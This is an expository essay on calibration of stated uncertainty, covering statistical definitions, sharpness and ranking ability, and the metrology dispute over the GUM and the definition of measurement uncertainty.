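# Calibration of predicted uncertainty: its meaning, its tests against error, and its limits across tasks and models

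## What it means for a stated uncertainty to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the stated uncertainty of a set of predictions and their actual errors. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on about 30% of them, the 30% forecasts are calibrated. A model that predicts the energies of molecules, each with a margin of 0.02 electronvolts, is calibrated if its errors are typically about that size. Meteorologists were among the first to judge forecasts this way, and the idea has since spread to statistics, chemistry and machine learning. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) notes that some of the older literature calls calibration "reliability" or "validity".

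People and programs act on stated uncertainties, so wrong ones do harm even when the predictions are good. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. The filter combines each new estimate of an object's position with the earlier ones, and gives the new estimate more weight when its stated variance is smaller. If the stated variances are too small, the track follows noisy estimates too closely.

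The word "calibration" can also mean adjusting uncertainties until they fit, which is more clearly called recalibration. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, describe the confusion this causes and add that many authors also count accurate predictions as part of calibration.

### Predictions, errors and stated uncertainties

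A prediction V might be a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, a calculated property of a molecule or a program's estimate of where a car is. To check it one needs a reference value R: a later observation, say, or a careful measurement, or the result of a much more expensive calculation. The error is the reference value minus the prediction,

E = R − V

so a positive error means that the prediction was too low. The stated uncertainty u is the number that comes with V and tells the user how far off V may be.

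Reference values can be uncertain too. In *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, a study of uncertainties in computational chemistry, Pernot (2023) therefore compares errors with the combined uncertainty u = √(u_R² + u_V²), where u_R is the uncertainty of the reference value and u_V is that of the prediction. When u_R is much smaller than u_V, u is approximately u_V.

A single error reveals very little about a single uncertainty. If the stated uncertainty u is 3 and the error is 0.4, we can't tell whether the uncertainty was too large or the prediction was lucky. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, treats each error as a random draw from a distribution of any shape with mean zero and standard deviation u. A small u should therefore come with a small error, but a large u can come with an error anywhere from small to large. Only a collection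 of cases can show whether the uncertainties fit the errors. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore call calibration a joint property of the predictions and the events that occur.

Here is a small collection to think with. One model makes eight predictions of the same kind of quantity, all in the same unit.

| Case | Stated uncertainty u | Error E |
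|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 | −4.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3 | −1.5 |

The errors in cases 5 to 8 are mostly larger than those in cases 1 to 4, as they should be. In each half, three of the four errors are no bigger than u, and the fourth is 1.5 times u. Four errors are positive and four negative, so there is no obvious bias. Cases 2 and 8 have errors of the same size although their uncertainties differ threefold, but random draws can produce such matches. Nothing here looks badly wrong, though eight cases would reveal only a gross fault.

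### Calibration for each form of uncertainty

Uncertainties come in several forms, and each needs its own definition of calibration.

The commonest form for a numerical prediction is a standard deviation. Metrology, the science of measurement, calls an uncertainty in this form a standard uncertainty. Levi and colleagues define calibration for it as follows, where the bar means "among the cases in which":

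mean(E² | u = σ) = σ², for every value σ that the uncertainty takes

If the stated uncertainty u is calibrated, the squared errors of all predictions with u = 3 should average 9. Individual errors need not be near 3, and squaring keeps errors of opposite sign from cancelling. Since a model may never give exactly the same u twice, in practice one groups predictions with similar values.

One weakness of this formula is that it does not distinguish steady bias from scatter. A thermometer that always reads exactly one degree low and has a stated uncertainty of u = 1 satisfies it, even though subtracting the bias would remove the error. Pernot checks for bias separately rather than including its absence in the definition of calibration, which seems right.

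An uncertainty can also take the form of an interval with a probability attached. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a paper of 1982, quotes a typical weather forecast of this kind: a 75% probability that today's maximum temperature in Denver will lie between 63 and 67 °F. Such intervals are calibrated if their coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the reference value, equals the stated probability:

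P(lower end ≤ R ≤ upper end) = p

If a model's stated uncertainty is calibrated, its 90% intervals should contain the reference value 90% of the time. If they contain it only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident, and if they contain it 99% of the time, it is underconfident. Converting a standard deviation into an interval depends on the shape of the error distribution. For normally distributed errors, an interval of 1.64 standard deviations either side of the predicted value covers 90% of cases. The factor is different for other shapes, so a model can have good standard deviations and still give poor intervals.

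Some models output a full probability distribution over the possible values. From it one can read off quantiles: the 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome will stay below with probability 90%, according to the model. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call such forecasts calibrated if

share of cases with R ≤ (predicted p quantile) → p, for every p between 0 and 1

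as the number of cases grows. About 10% of reference values should fall below the predicted 0.1 quantile, half of them below the predicted median, and so on. Coverage of the intervals follows at once. If 5% of outcomes fall below the 0.05 quantile and 95% below the 0.95 quantile, the interval between the two covers 90%.

Statisticians often express the same condition using the probability integral transform, or PIT. For each case, the PIT is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

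Where an answer can only be right or wrong, the uncertainty is usually a confidence, the stated probability that the answer is correct. The definition is the one that forecasters of rain have long used:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many definitions of calibration are equivalent for events with two possible outcomes, where a single probability describes the whole forecast. These definitions differ when there are three or more outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster always gives probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three outcomes that occur 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. The forecaster's top choice is the first outcome, with 40% confidence, and it is right 40% of the time. This forecaster meets the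 definition above, even though the second outcome happens more often than the first.

A stricter requirement underlies all of these. Across all the occasions on which the model issued a particular distribution, the outcomes must follow exactly that distribution. Tsyplakov (2011) named this auto-calibration in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*. Resin and colleagues place it at the top of their hierarchy of definitions. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to check for numerical outcomes, and the weaker definitions exist largely because people can check them.

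There are now dozens of definitions of calibration. Derr and colleagues call them a "jungle" and report that they gave up trying to list them. They doubt that any one definition is right for all purposes, and give the example of a system that Wisconsin schools used to predict which pupils would graduate on time. Among pupils who received a predicted probability p, the share who graduated was not p, so the system was not calibrated in the ordinary sense. But pupils whom the authorities classed as "high risk" based on these predictions did graduate less often than the others. That may be enough for deciding whom to help first, but it is not enough for estimating how many will drop out.

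### Accuracy, sharpness and ranking ability

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Dawid mentions a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. If it rains on 30% of days, the forecast is always 30%, and it is calibrated. But it is useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella today, because it does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Kuleshov and colleagues note that, for numerical outcomes, a model that ignores its inputs and always outputs the overall distribution of outcomes is likewise calibrated. The equivalent in the table of eight cases would be to replace every u with about 2.2, the square root of the average u².

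What does such a forecaster lack? Three different properties are in play, and the literature sometimes runs them together.

Accuracy is how small the errors are. If one model has typical errors of 0.1 and states u = 0.1, and another has typical errors of 10 and states u = 10, both are calibrated, but the first is the better choice. Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared LeNet, an early image classifier, with a much later ResNet. LeNet's average confidence closely matched the share of its answers that were correct. The ResNet got more answers right, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Derr and colleagues summarize the usual view as accuracy making predictions useful and calibration making them trustworthy.

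Levi and colleagues deliberately separate calibration from accuracy, while Wibbeke and colleagues define calibration so that it includes accurate predictions. When a model fails the combined standard, its user does not know whether to repair the predictions or the uncertainties, which need quite different repairs, though there is some merit in having a single word for everything one wants from a model.

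Sharpness is how narrow the stated uncertainties are, whether or not they are right. For full distributions, Kuleshov and colleagues measure it by the average variance of the forecasts, so a lower number means a sharper model. Because sharpness does not depend on reference values, anyone can improve it by dividing every stated uncertainty u by ten, so sharpness alone does not show that the uncertainties are accurate.

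Gneiting and colleagues use a simple model of the weather to show what sharpness adds to calibration. Each day, the state of the atmosphere is a number μ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster observes μ and issues exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both produce flat PIT histograms, but the ideal forecaster's distributions have half the variance because they use the information in μ.

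This leads to their rule for choosing between forecasters, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured that following the rule would lead to the ideal forecaster, and Tsyplakov later showed that it does, provided that calibration means auto-calibration and a suitable score measures sharpness. As Pernot points out, though, sharpness has no target value, so the rule gives little help to someone who has only one set of uncertainties and wants to know whether to believe them.

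Ranking ability is how consistently cases with larger errors get higher uncertainties. For answers that are right or wrong, the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Because only the order of the confidences matters, a model that inflates all of them by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, but its calibration gets worse. The constant forecaster has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5.

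A model with well-calibrated confidence can give a good estimate of how many of its answers are wrong but a rather poor indication of which ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews results for language models answering factual questions and finds AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It then simulates a model with well-calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Reducing that model's error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would mean also withholding 52% of its correct answers.

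The same is true of numerical errors. Multiplying every u in the table by ten does not change the order of the cases, but a stated uncertainty of 30 for an error of 2.0 is no longer very useful.

### The quantile definition and the objection to it

A model's uncertainties can vary from case to case, and so look informative, even when the variation is unrelated to the model's errors. This is harder to spot than a forecaster who gives the same forecast every day. Much of the recent work on defining calibration has been driven by the question of whether a definition rules out such uninformative variation.

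By 2007 statisticians had reason to distrust flat PIT histograms. Gneiting and colleagues added two deliberately bad forecasters to their weather model and simulated 10,000 days. The "unfocused" forecaster knows the correct distribution but blends it with a copy shifted randomly up or down by one unit. The other, taken from an earlier paper by Hamill, picks at random each day between a forecast that is half a unit too high, one that is half a unit too low and one that is too wide, so its forecast is wrong every day. Yet the histograms for all four forecasters in the simulation were essentially flat, because the errors on different days cancel out. The histogram for Hamill's forecaster never departs from perfect flatness by more than about 0.003. Gneiting and colleagues therefore distinguished several modes of calibration and asked for sharpness as well.

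Kuleshov and colleagues brought the quantile definition into deep learning in 2018, along with a method for correcting miscalibrated quantiles. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the quantile that a model labels 95%, the method relabels that quantile as 80%. It corrects the whole range this way by fitting an increasing curve to the observed share of outcomes below each quantile. They also paired calibration with sharpness, as Gneiting and colleagues did, because a calibrated forecast can be uninformative.

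A year later, Levi and colleagues objected that the definition itself was flawed because it averages over the entire dataset. The observed share of outcomes below each quantile can only rise as the quantile's label rises, so an increasing curve can always map the labels to the observed shares. Relabelling the quantiles can therefore make any model satisfy the definition, up to sampling error, even if its uncertainties are unrelated to its errors.

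They support this with an example that needs no data. The outcome y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each case, the model draws a number z independently from the same distribution and forecasts a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with width |z|. The PIT of this forecast depends only on the ratio y/|z|. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1 follows a Cauchy distribution of width 1, and taking the absolute value of z doesn't change this because the distribution of y is symmetric. So y/|z| has exactly the distribution used to compute the PIT, and the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every predicted quantile therefore has the right share of outcomes below it, and the forecasts are calibrated by the quantile definition even though their widths carry no information about the outcome.

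The Cauchy distribution has no standard deviation, so a definition that uses one cannot be applied to this case. The journal version, *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2022), instead uses a simulation of 50,000 cases in which the true spread of the outcome ranged from 0.1 to 1, depending on the input. Each case received a random number between 1 and 10 in place of a learned uncertainty. The paper then applied the relabelling method, using 6,000 separate cases. Afterwards, the expected and observed shares agreed almost perfectly, but a plot of stated against real standard deviations showed no relation between them.

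A model that assigns interval widths at random can satisfy the quantile definition, so satisfying it is not evidence that individual uncertainties are informative. The definition holds up better as a statement about the whole collection. The random model's 90% intervals do contain 90% of the outcomes, and a user who needs only that has not been misled. Measuring sharpness as well does not solve the problem. A forecaster with random widths will score worse on sharpness than a better calibrated one, but a user who has no such forecaster for comparison cannot detect the fault from the sharpness score alone.

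Levi and colleagues proposed the formula mean(E² | u = σ) = σ² as the remedy. Random uncertainties fail it because the squared errors then have the same average at every level of u, while the formula requires that average to grow with u. *Calibration tests beyond classification* also treats the quantile condition as too weak. But Levi and colleagues' formula tests only the mean square, so a model can pass with a badly wrong distribution shape. They recognised that a model can also pass by giving every case the same well-chosen u, and proposed reporting the coefficient of variation of the uncertainties (their standard deviation divided by their mean) as well, which is zero for such a model.

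### Average calibration, consistency and adaptivity

Levi and colleagues claimed that their definition captures calibration for each individual example. Pernot argued in 2023 that it does not, and separated three requirements that earlier work had tended to blur. All three use the z-score, the error in units of its own stated uncertainty:

Z = E / u

Average calibration means that the uncertainties match the size of the errors over the whole test set. One way to write it is mean(E²) ≈ mean(u²). This version ignores which error belongs to which uncertainty. Exchange the uncertainties in the table, so that cases 1 to 4 get u = 3 and cases 5 to 8 get u = 1, and neither mean changes, although the uncertainties now point the wrong way. Pernot regards a second version as more stringent:

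mean(Z²) ≈ 1

The exchange does show up here, because case 6 would have a z-score of −4.5. But uncertainties that are too small in some places can still offset others that are too large.

Consistency means that calibration holds separately at each level of stated uncertainty:

mean(Z² | u = σ) ≈ 1, for every σ

This is Levi's condition with both sides divided by σ².

Adaptivity means that calibration holds separately for each kind of input:

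mean(Z² | X = x) ≈ 1, for every x

where X is some feature of the thing predicted, such as the mass of a molecule. Pernot took the word from work on conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn the output of any model into intervals or sets with a guaranteed coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds on average over inputs. The simplest version of the method for classification tends to cover too few of the hard cases and too many of the easy ones. If half of all inputs are easy and their 90% intervals cover 98%, while the intervals for the hard half cover 82%, the average is exactly 90%, and anyone with a hard case gets less than was promised. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the stronger requirement conditional coverage.

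Consistency and adaptivity each imply average calibration if they hold at every level, because uncertainties that are calibrated within every group are also calibrated on average across the groups. Neither property implies the other, as two hypothetical models of molecules illustrate.

In the first case, half the molecules are light and half are heavy. The squared errors average 1 for the light ones and 9 for the heavy ones, so they average 5 overall. The model states u = √5, about 2.24, for every molecule. It is consistent because the mean squared error at this single level of uncertainty equals u². But the mean of Z² is 1/5 = 0.2 for light molecules and 9/5 = 1.8 for heavy ones, so the stated uncertainty is much too large for the light molecules and too small for the heavy ones.

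For the second, let the squared errors average 1.8 for light and heavy molecules alike, and let the model choose between u = 1 and u = 3 by tossing a coin. Among the light molecules, those with u = 1 have a mean Z² of 1.8 and those with u = 3 have a mean Z² of 1.8/9 = 0.2. Half of each gives 1. The same goes for the heavy ones, so the model is adaptive with respect to mass. It is plainly not consistent: the mean of Z² is 1.8 at one level of uncertainty and 0.2 at the other. (Comparing mean E² with mean u² would have rejected this model straight away, with 1.8 against 5, so the two versions of average calibration are not interchangeable either.)

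Real uncertainties show the first kind of failure. Pernot examined 13,885 predicted atomization energies, the energies needed to break molecules into separate atoms, from a neural network that its developers had already recalibrated. The mean of Z² over the whole set was a satisfactory 0.96. It also stayed close to 1 across most levels of stated uncertainty, rising only above about 0.02 electronvolts, where there were few cases. Plotting the z-scores against molecular mass revealed a problem that these usual checks had not. The uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main cluster, which lies around 125 to 130 daltons, and slightly too small for heavier ones.

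Consistency and adaptivity are not independent in every case. Suppose X includes everything the model used, not just the mass, and the model computes u deterministically from X. Then the cases that share a value of u are made up of smaller groups that share a value of X, and if the mean of Z² is 1 in every smaller group, it must be 1 in the larger one. Complete adaptivity therefore implies consistency. Tsyplakov proved the corresponding result for full distributions, showing that a forecast calibrated given all the information behind it is also auto-calibrated. The converse fails because a forecaster may use only part of the information. In practice, people check adaptivity only against mass or a handful of other features, so consistency still needs a separate check.

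Perfect adaptivity would mean that the uncertainty is right for each individual prediction, which is what most users would like. Pernot reports that this cannot be achieved with finite data. A test can only average over groups of similar cases. Smaller groups come closer to testing the prediction for a single molecule or day, but each contains fewer errors, and with too few errors it is hard to tell a fault in the uncertainties from chance.

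## What the ISO guide means by measurement uncertainty

A laboratory that weighs an object has to state an uncertainty for that one result, usually without ever learning the error in it. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) sets out the rules metrologists have agreed on for doing this. Many people call it the ISO guide because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) organised its writing.

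The guide grew out of a disagreement between national laboratories over how to express measurement uncertainty. The foreword to the current edition, *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2008), gives the history. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that there was no international consensus and asked the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to seek one. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories and had 21 replies by early 1979. Almost all the laboratories that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. Experts from 11 laboratories then wrote a short recommendation in 1980, which ISO took on expanding. Seven international organisations published the finished guide in 1993, and in 1997 they founded the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which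 has maintained it since.

Much of the guide's design follows from the need to pass uncertainties on from one measurement to the next. If a national institute weighs a standard kilogram and a factory uses that kilogram to check its balances, the institute's uncertainty becomes part of the factory's. The total uncertainty should therefore be calculable directly from its parts, however they are grouped. Variances allow this because they add when errors are independent. The guide therefore has everyone express each part as a standard deviation, the square root of a variance.

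### From the measurand to an uncertainty

A measurement starts with defining the measurand, the particular quantity to be measured. A vague definition is a source of uncertainty, and how full the definition has to be depends on the accuracy needed. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for an accuracy of a millimetre. For an accuracy of a micrometre, the definition must also specify the temperature and pressure, since warming the bar by one degree lengthens it by more than ten micrometres.

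The guide defines uncertainty as a "parameter, associated with the result of a measurement ...". The parameter is usually a standard deviation. The dispersion covers more than the scatter of repeated readings. If a thermometer may be off by a constant amount of up to half a degree in either direction, ten identical readings show no scatter, but the true temperature could still reasonably be anywhere within half a degree of them.

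Laboratories work out the components of an uncertainty in two ways. A Type A evaluation is a statistical analysis of repeated observations. For n independent readings with standard deviation s, the best estimate is usually their mean, and the standard uncertainty of the mean is

u = s / √n

In one of the guide's examples, 20 temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty u of the mean is 1.49/√20 = 0.33 °C.

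A Type B evaluation draws on other information, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or long experience with an instrument. Sometimes it takes a single division. A certificate for a one-kilogram mass standard gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms at three standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. At other times one knows only limits. If the value surely lies within a distance a of the best estimate, and nothing favours one part of that range over another, the rule is to treat all values in it as equally likely. The standard deviation is then

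u = a / √3

JCGM makes a good case that Type B evaluations, which rest on degrees of belief, can be as reliable as statistical ones, although people trained in statistics may consider them inferior. A standard deviation calculated from a few readings is itself quite uncertain. For normally distributed readings, its relative uncertainty is 24% with ten readings and still 10% with fifty. A specification backed by years of experience may be just as reliable.

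The two types also do not correspond to random and systematic errors. They classify how someone evaluated an uncertainty, because the same effect can be random for one person and systematic for another. When an institute calibrates a weight, random disturbances leave a small error in the value it certifies. Everyone who later relies on that value has the same error in every measurement.

An uncertainty budget lists the components of uncertainty and combines them. In an example from the guide, someone measures a voltage of 0.928571 V with a digital voltmeter, 20 months after its last calibration. The mean of the repeated readings has a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts (µV). The manufacturer specifies an accuracy of 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the 1 V range. The limit on the instrument's own error is therefore taken as 13 + 2 = 15 µV.

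| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | Calculation | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the readings | Type A | s/√n | 12 µV |
| Voltmeter, within ±15 µV | Type B | 15/√3 | 8.7 µV |
| Combined | | √(12² + 8.7²) | 15 µV |

The combined figure is 15 µV and not 20.7, because independent errors often partly cancel. Metrologists call the general rule the law of propagation of uncertainty. For a result that depends on several independent inputs,

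u_c² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + …

where u_c is the combined standard uncertainty and each c is the amount by which the result changes when that input changes by one unit. In the voltmeter example both are 1. The rule is only approximate when the result does not depend on the inputs in a straight line.

The formula also needs an extra term when inputs share a source of error. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series, all calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. The formula for independent inputs gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the chain. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten calibrated values and is added ten times.

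Users often want an interval rather than a standard deviation, so they multiply u_c by a coverage factor k, usually between 2 and 3, to get the expanded uncertainty U. With k = 2, the voltage is 0.928571 V ± 30 µV. If the distribution is roughly normal and enough data went into the evaluation, an interval with k = 2 has about 95% coverage. JCGM cautions that the coverage is usually rather uncertain, particularly for levels close to 100%, because people seldom know the tails of the distribution well. Anyone who reports U must also report k, so that the next user can divide by it to recover u_c.

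In these examples, calibrating a voltmeter means relating its readings to standards of known value, so that one can correct or adjust the instrument. This differs from the statistical meaning of "calibration". A newly calibrated voltmeter can still have a stated uncertainty that is far too small, while a crude instrument never compared with a standard can have statistically well-calibrated uncertainties, provided that its large errors come with equally large uncertainties. The standards also have uncertainties, which belong in the uncertainty budget of every instrument that depends on those standards.

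### Why the guide separates uncertainty from error

JCGM calls error and uncertainty "completely different concepts". The error is the difference between the result and the value of the measurand. Knowing the error exactly would require knowing that value exactly, which would make the measurement unnecessary. The guide therefore treats both the true value and the error as unknowable. A laboratory can, however, work out the uncertainty from the information it has.

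A result can therefore be almost exactly right even when its uncertainty is large. The voltage above might by luck be off by only 1 µV without anyone knowing, and the readings and the specification would still justify an uncertainty of 15 µV. The University of Reading's *Error and uncertainty* treats a measurement's error as a single draw from a distribution that the uncertainty describes, as Pernot does for a prediction's error.

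An annex to the guide claims, more boldly, that defining uncertainty through the values that one could attribute to the measurand "uncouples the often confusing connection" between uncertainty and two unknowable quantities, true value and error. Antonio Possolo, a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the passage in *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads* (Possolo, 2021), his review of a paper on the subject. Ehrlich observes in *Terminological Aspects of the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* that the guide sometimes implies that true value and error are of little or no use in analysing measurements.

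Possolo recalls how Ronald Collé, who convened the working group that prepared the ground for the guide, described the two camps in an old dispute in 1987. The "classical" camp sorted uncertainties by whether the errors behind them were random or systematic, and combined the two sorts by different methods. The "romantic" camp considered only how someone had estimated each uncertainty, and used the same formulas for all of them. The guide adopted the romantic approach, which requires a standard deviation even for a fixed offset of unknown size. Such an offset doesn't vary, so its standard deviation can't describe variation, but it can describe how much someone knows about the offset.

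### Testing uncertainties under the guide's own rules

*Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide* (2010) argues that the concept of statistical consistency does not apply to results based on the GUM, which is one strict answer to whether an uncertainty can be tested against an error if nobody can know the error. A test of consistency treats the values from several laboratories as random draws around a common true value, with the stated uncertainties as their standard deviations. The paper argues that a result under the guide is instead a distribution that represents a state of knowledge about the measurand, centred on the measured value.

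The guide is less strict and allows several checks against data. JCGM describes testing whether a measuring system works properly by comparing the observed standard deviation of its results with the one the budget predicts. The comparison includes only components that could make the results vary. Suppose someone repeats the whole series of voltage readings many times with the same voltmeter. The means should scatter by about 12 µV, not 15, because the remaining component represents an instrument offset that stays much the same from one series to the next. The check can therefore reveal a wrong figure for the scatter but not a wrong allowance for the offset.

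A measurement can determine an instrument's error when it uses a standard whose own uncertainty is negligible for the purpose. The guide gives the example of an inspector who tests a commercial scale with a set of well-calibrated weights. The exact masses of the weights are still unknown, but their uncertainties are negligible compared with the accuracy that the test requires, so the inspector can treat the measurement as determining the error of the scale.

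JCGM also asks laboratories to revise the mathematical model of a measurement whenever data, including independent determinations of the same measurand, show that the model is incomplete. If two laboratories measure the same bar and their results differ by ten times their combined uncertainty, at least one laboratory's model is incomplete.

The guide itself gives a strong reason for such checks. After listing ten possible sources of uncertainty, it acknowledges that nobody can account for an unrecognised systematic effect. Such an effect contributes to the error but not to the stated uncertainty. A laboratory can therefore follow every rule and still state uncertainties that are too small, and rechecking its uncertainty budget may not reveal the fault.

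The guide allows uncertainties to be tested, provided that uncertainty is not confused with error. It rules out perfect knowledge of the true value or the error, but a test needs only a reference value that is good enough for the purpose. The guide's introduction calls for intervals whose coverage probability "corresponds in a realistic way with that required", which is close to requiring calibration. The guide does not include a method for deciding whether results are compatible with each other, since JCGM places the uses of a finished uncertainty outside the guide's scope.

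### The objection that error and uncertainty are one concept

Von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase (2022), who work on satellite measurements of the atmosphere, reject the separation of error from uncertainty. In *Truth and uncertainty*, they argue that the two are the same concept under different names. Since Gauss in 1809, scientists have used "error" both for the actual difference between a measured value and the truth and for a statistical estimate of how large such differences tend to be. JCGM reserves "error" for the actual difference and has renamed the estimate "uncertainty". They think this changes the vocabulary but adds no new insight.

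They also doubt that uncertainty can be defined without reference to a true value. The guide's definition refers to the values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, the quantity one intends to measure. But to attribute a value to that quantity is to suppose that this may be its true value, so the definition still relies on the idea of a true value. A definition can refer to a true value even if nobody knows what it is. The height of the Colossus of Rhodes, for example, is a well-defined quantity, though nobody can measure it now.

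Their argument about the purpose of uncertainties matters most for calibration. Scientists use observations to test predictions. When the two disagree, someone has to judge whether an error in the observation could explain the gap, and that depends on how far the observation may be from the truth. An uncertainty unrelated to the truth would be useless for this.

Von Clarmann and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that a budget includes every effect, but they point out, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that one can still refute it. A laboratory estimates its biases as well as it can and keeps the estimate until a test contradicts it. Such a test typically compares data from different measurement systems. If the data differ persistently by more than the systematic uncertainties allow, at least one budget is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the budgets are right, since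 two instruments may share a bias.

Possolo reviewed the manuscript in July 2021 and thought the conclusion correct, but found the guide less extreme than its critics claimed. The guide uses the word "error" 131 times, sometimes without disapproval, and JCGM describes the older idea of uncertainty, as a measure of the possible error, as "not inconsistent" with its own. Possolo suggested thinking of errors as the "carriers" of uncertainty, as photons are the carriers of light. He agreed with the critics about the annex, however. When NIST certifies a reference material, it presents the certified value as an estimate of the true value, so the uncertainty on the certificate must concern the difference between the two, which is the error.

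The review also contains a good example of how a budget can fail. When several laboratories measure the same quantity, one can write the value that laboratory j reports as

m_j = μ + λ_j + ε_j

Here μ is the true value, ε_j is the error that the laboratory's stated uncertainty covers, and λ_j is a further error of that laboratory, perhaps from its method or from the way it calibrates its instruments. Both errors are positive when the reported value is too high. The λ's can be detected only when the laboratories compare their results and the values scatter more than expected from the stated uncertainties. If every laboratory states u = 1 and the results have a standard deviation of 2, the λ's must have a standard deviation of roughly √(2² − 1²) = 1.7. Metrologists call this missing part dark uncertainty. The comparison would not reveal a bias that all the laboratories share, because it moves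 every result by the same amount.

Raghu Kacker takes the opposite side in *Removing divergence of JCGM documents from the GUM (1993)* (2016). Kacker considers the break with true value and error the guide's great contribution, and objects that JCGM has reversed it. The guide treats uncertainty operationally, as the dispersion of the values that one could attribute to an unknown quantity. JCGM's later supplements instead use coverage intervals that contain the true value with a stated probability, which ties uncertainty to the true value again. Kacker wants JCGM either to remove the disparities or to stop calling these documents supplements to the GUM.

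Kacker is right that the two views differ, as the voltmeter example shows. The voltmeter's user knew only the limits of ±15 µV and therefore allowed 8.7 µV for the instrument. Suppose the manufacturer was cautious and voltmeters of this type are typically only 3 µV off. On the operational view, 8.7 µV is still a reasonable use of the available information, though as a matter of calibration it is almost three times too large. Both judgements can be correct, but von Clarmann and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. According to the guide's introduction, uncertainties are stated so that users can assess how reliable a result is, and the size of the actual errors matters more to those users than whether someone reasoned well from a cautious specification.

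### The dispute over the definition

JCGM has since moved further from Kacker's position. Its new introduction to the guide, GUM-1 (*Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*, 2023), defines measurement uncertainty as "doubt about the true value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Under this definition, standard uncertainties, coverage intervals and probability distributions are ways of expressing that doubt. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) traces the wording to a guide that Possolo wrote for NIST in 2015.

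The next step would have been to change the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), JCGM's dictionary of the field. Its third edition still defines uncertainty as a "non-negative parameter" that describes the dispersion of the values attributed to a measurand. On 2 July 2025 JCGM held a webinar on replacing that definition with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". JCGM had dropped the word "true" as redundant.

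Walter Bich, who convenes the working group responsible for the guide, argued for the change in *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025). He wrote that the present definition is too close to that of standard uncertainty, so people confuse the concept with one way of expressing it. He also considered it too narrow, because modern measurements may yield several quantities at once or come out of an algorithm, and a single non-negative number does not always describe what remains uncertain. Results that are categories, such as the output of an AI classifier, can also be in doubt. The change would not affect how laboratories calculate uncertainty.

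Possolo's case rests more on what the doubt is about. We know what number the instrument gave but not the value of the measurand, so a definition of uncertainty should mention the measurand. Possolo compares uncertainty to a fog that surrounds the true value and comes from measurement error.

Members of the working group in charge of the vocabulary replied in December 2025. In *What is measurement uncertainty?*, Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object to three changes. First, uncertainty would become a psychological entity instead of a mathematical one, and they ask whether any metrologist wants to write budgets as lists of doubts. Second, uncertainty would concern an unknown true value instead of the validity of a known measured value. Third, it would apply only where the measurand has a single true value. Most everyday measurands have no such value because their definitions leave some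 latitude, as with the length of a steel bar when no temperature is specified.

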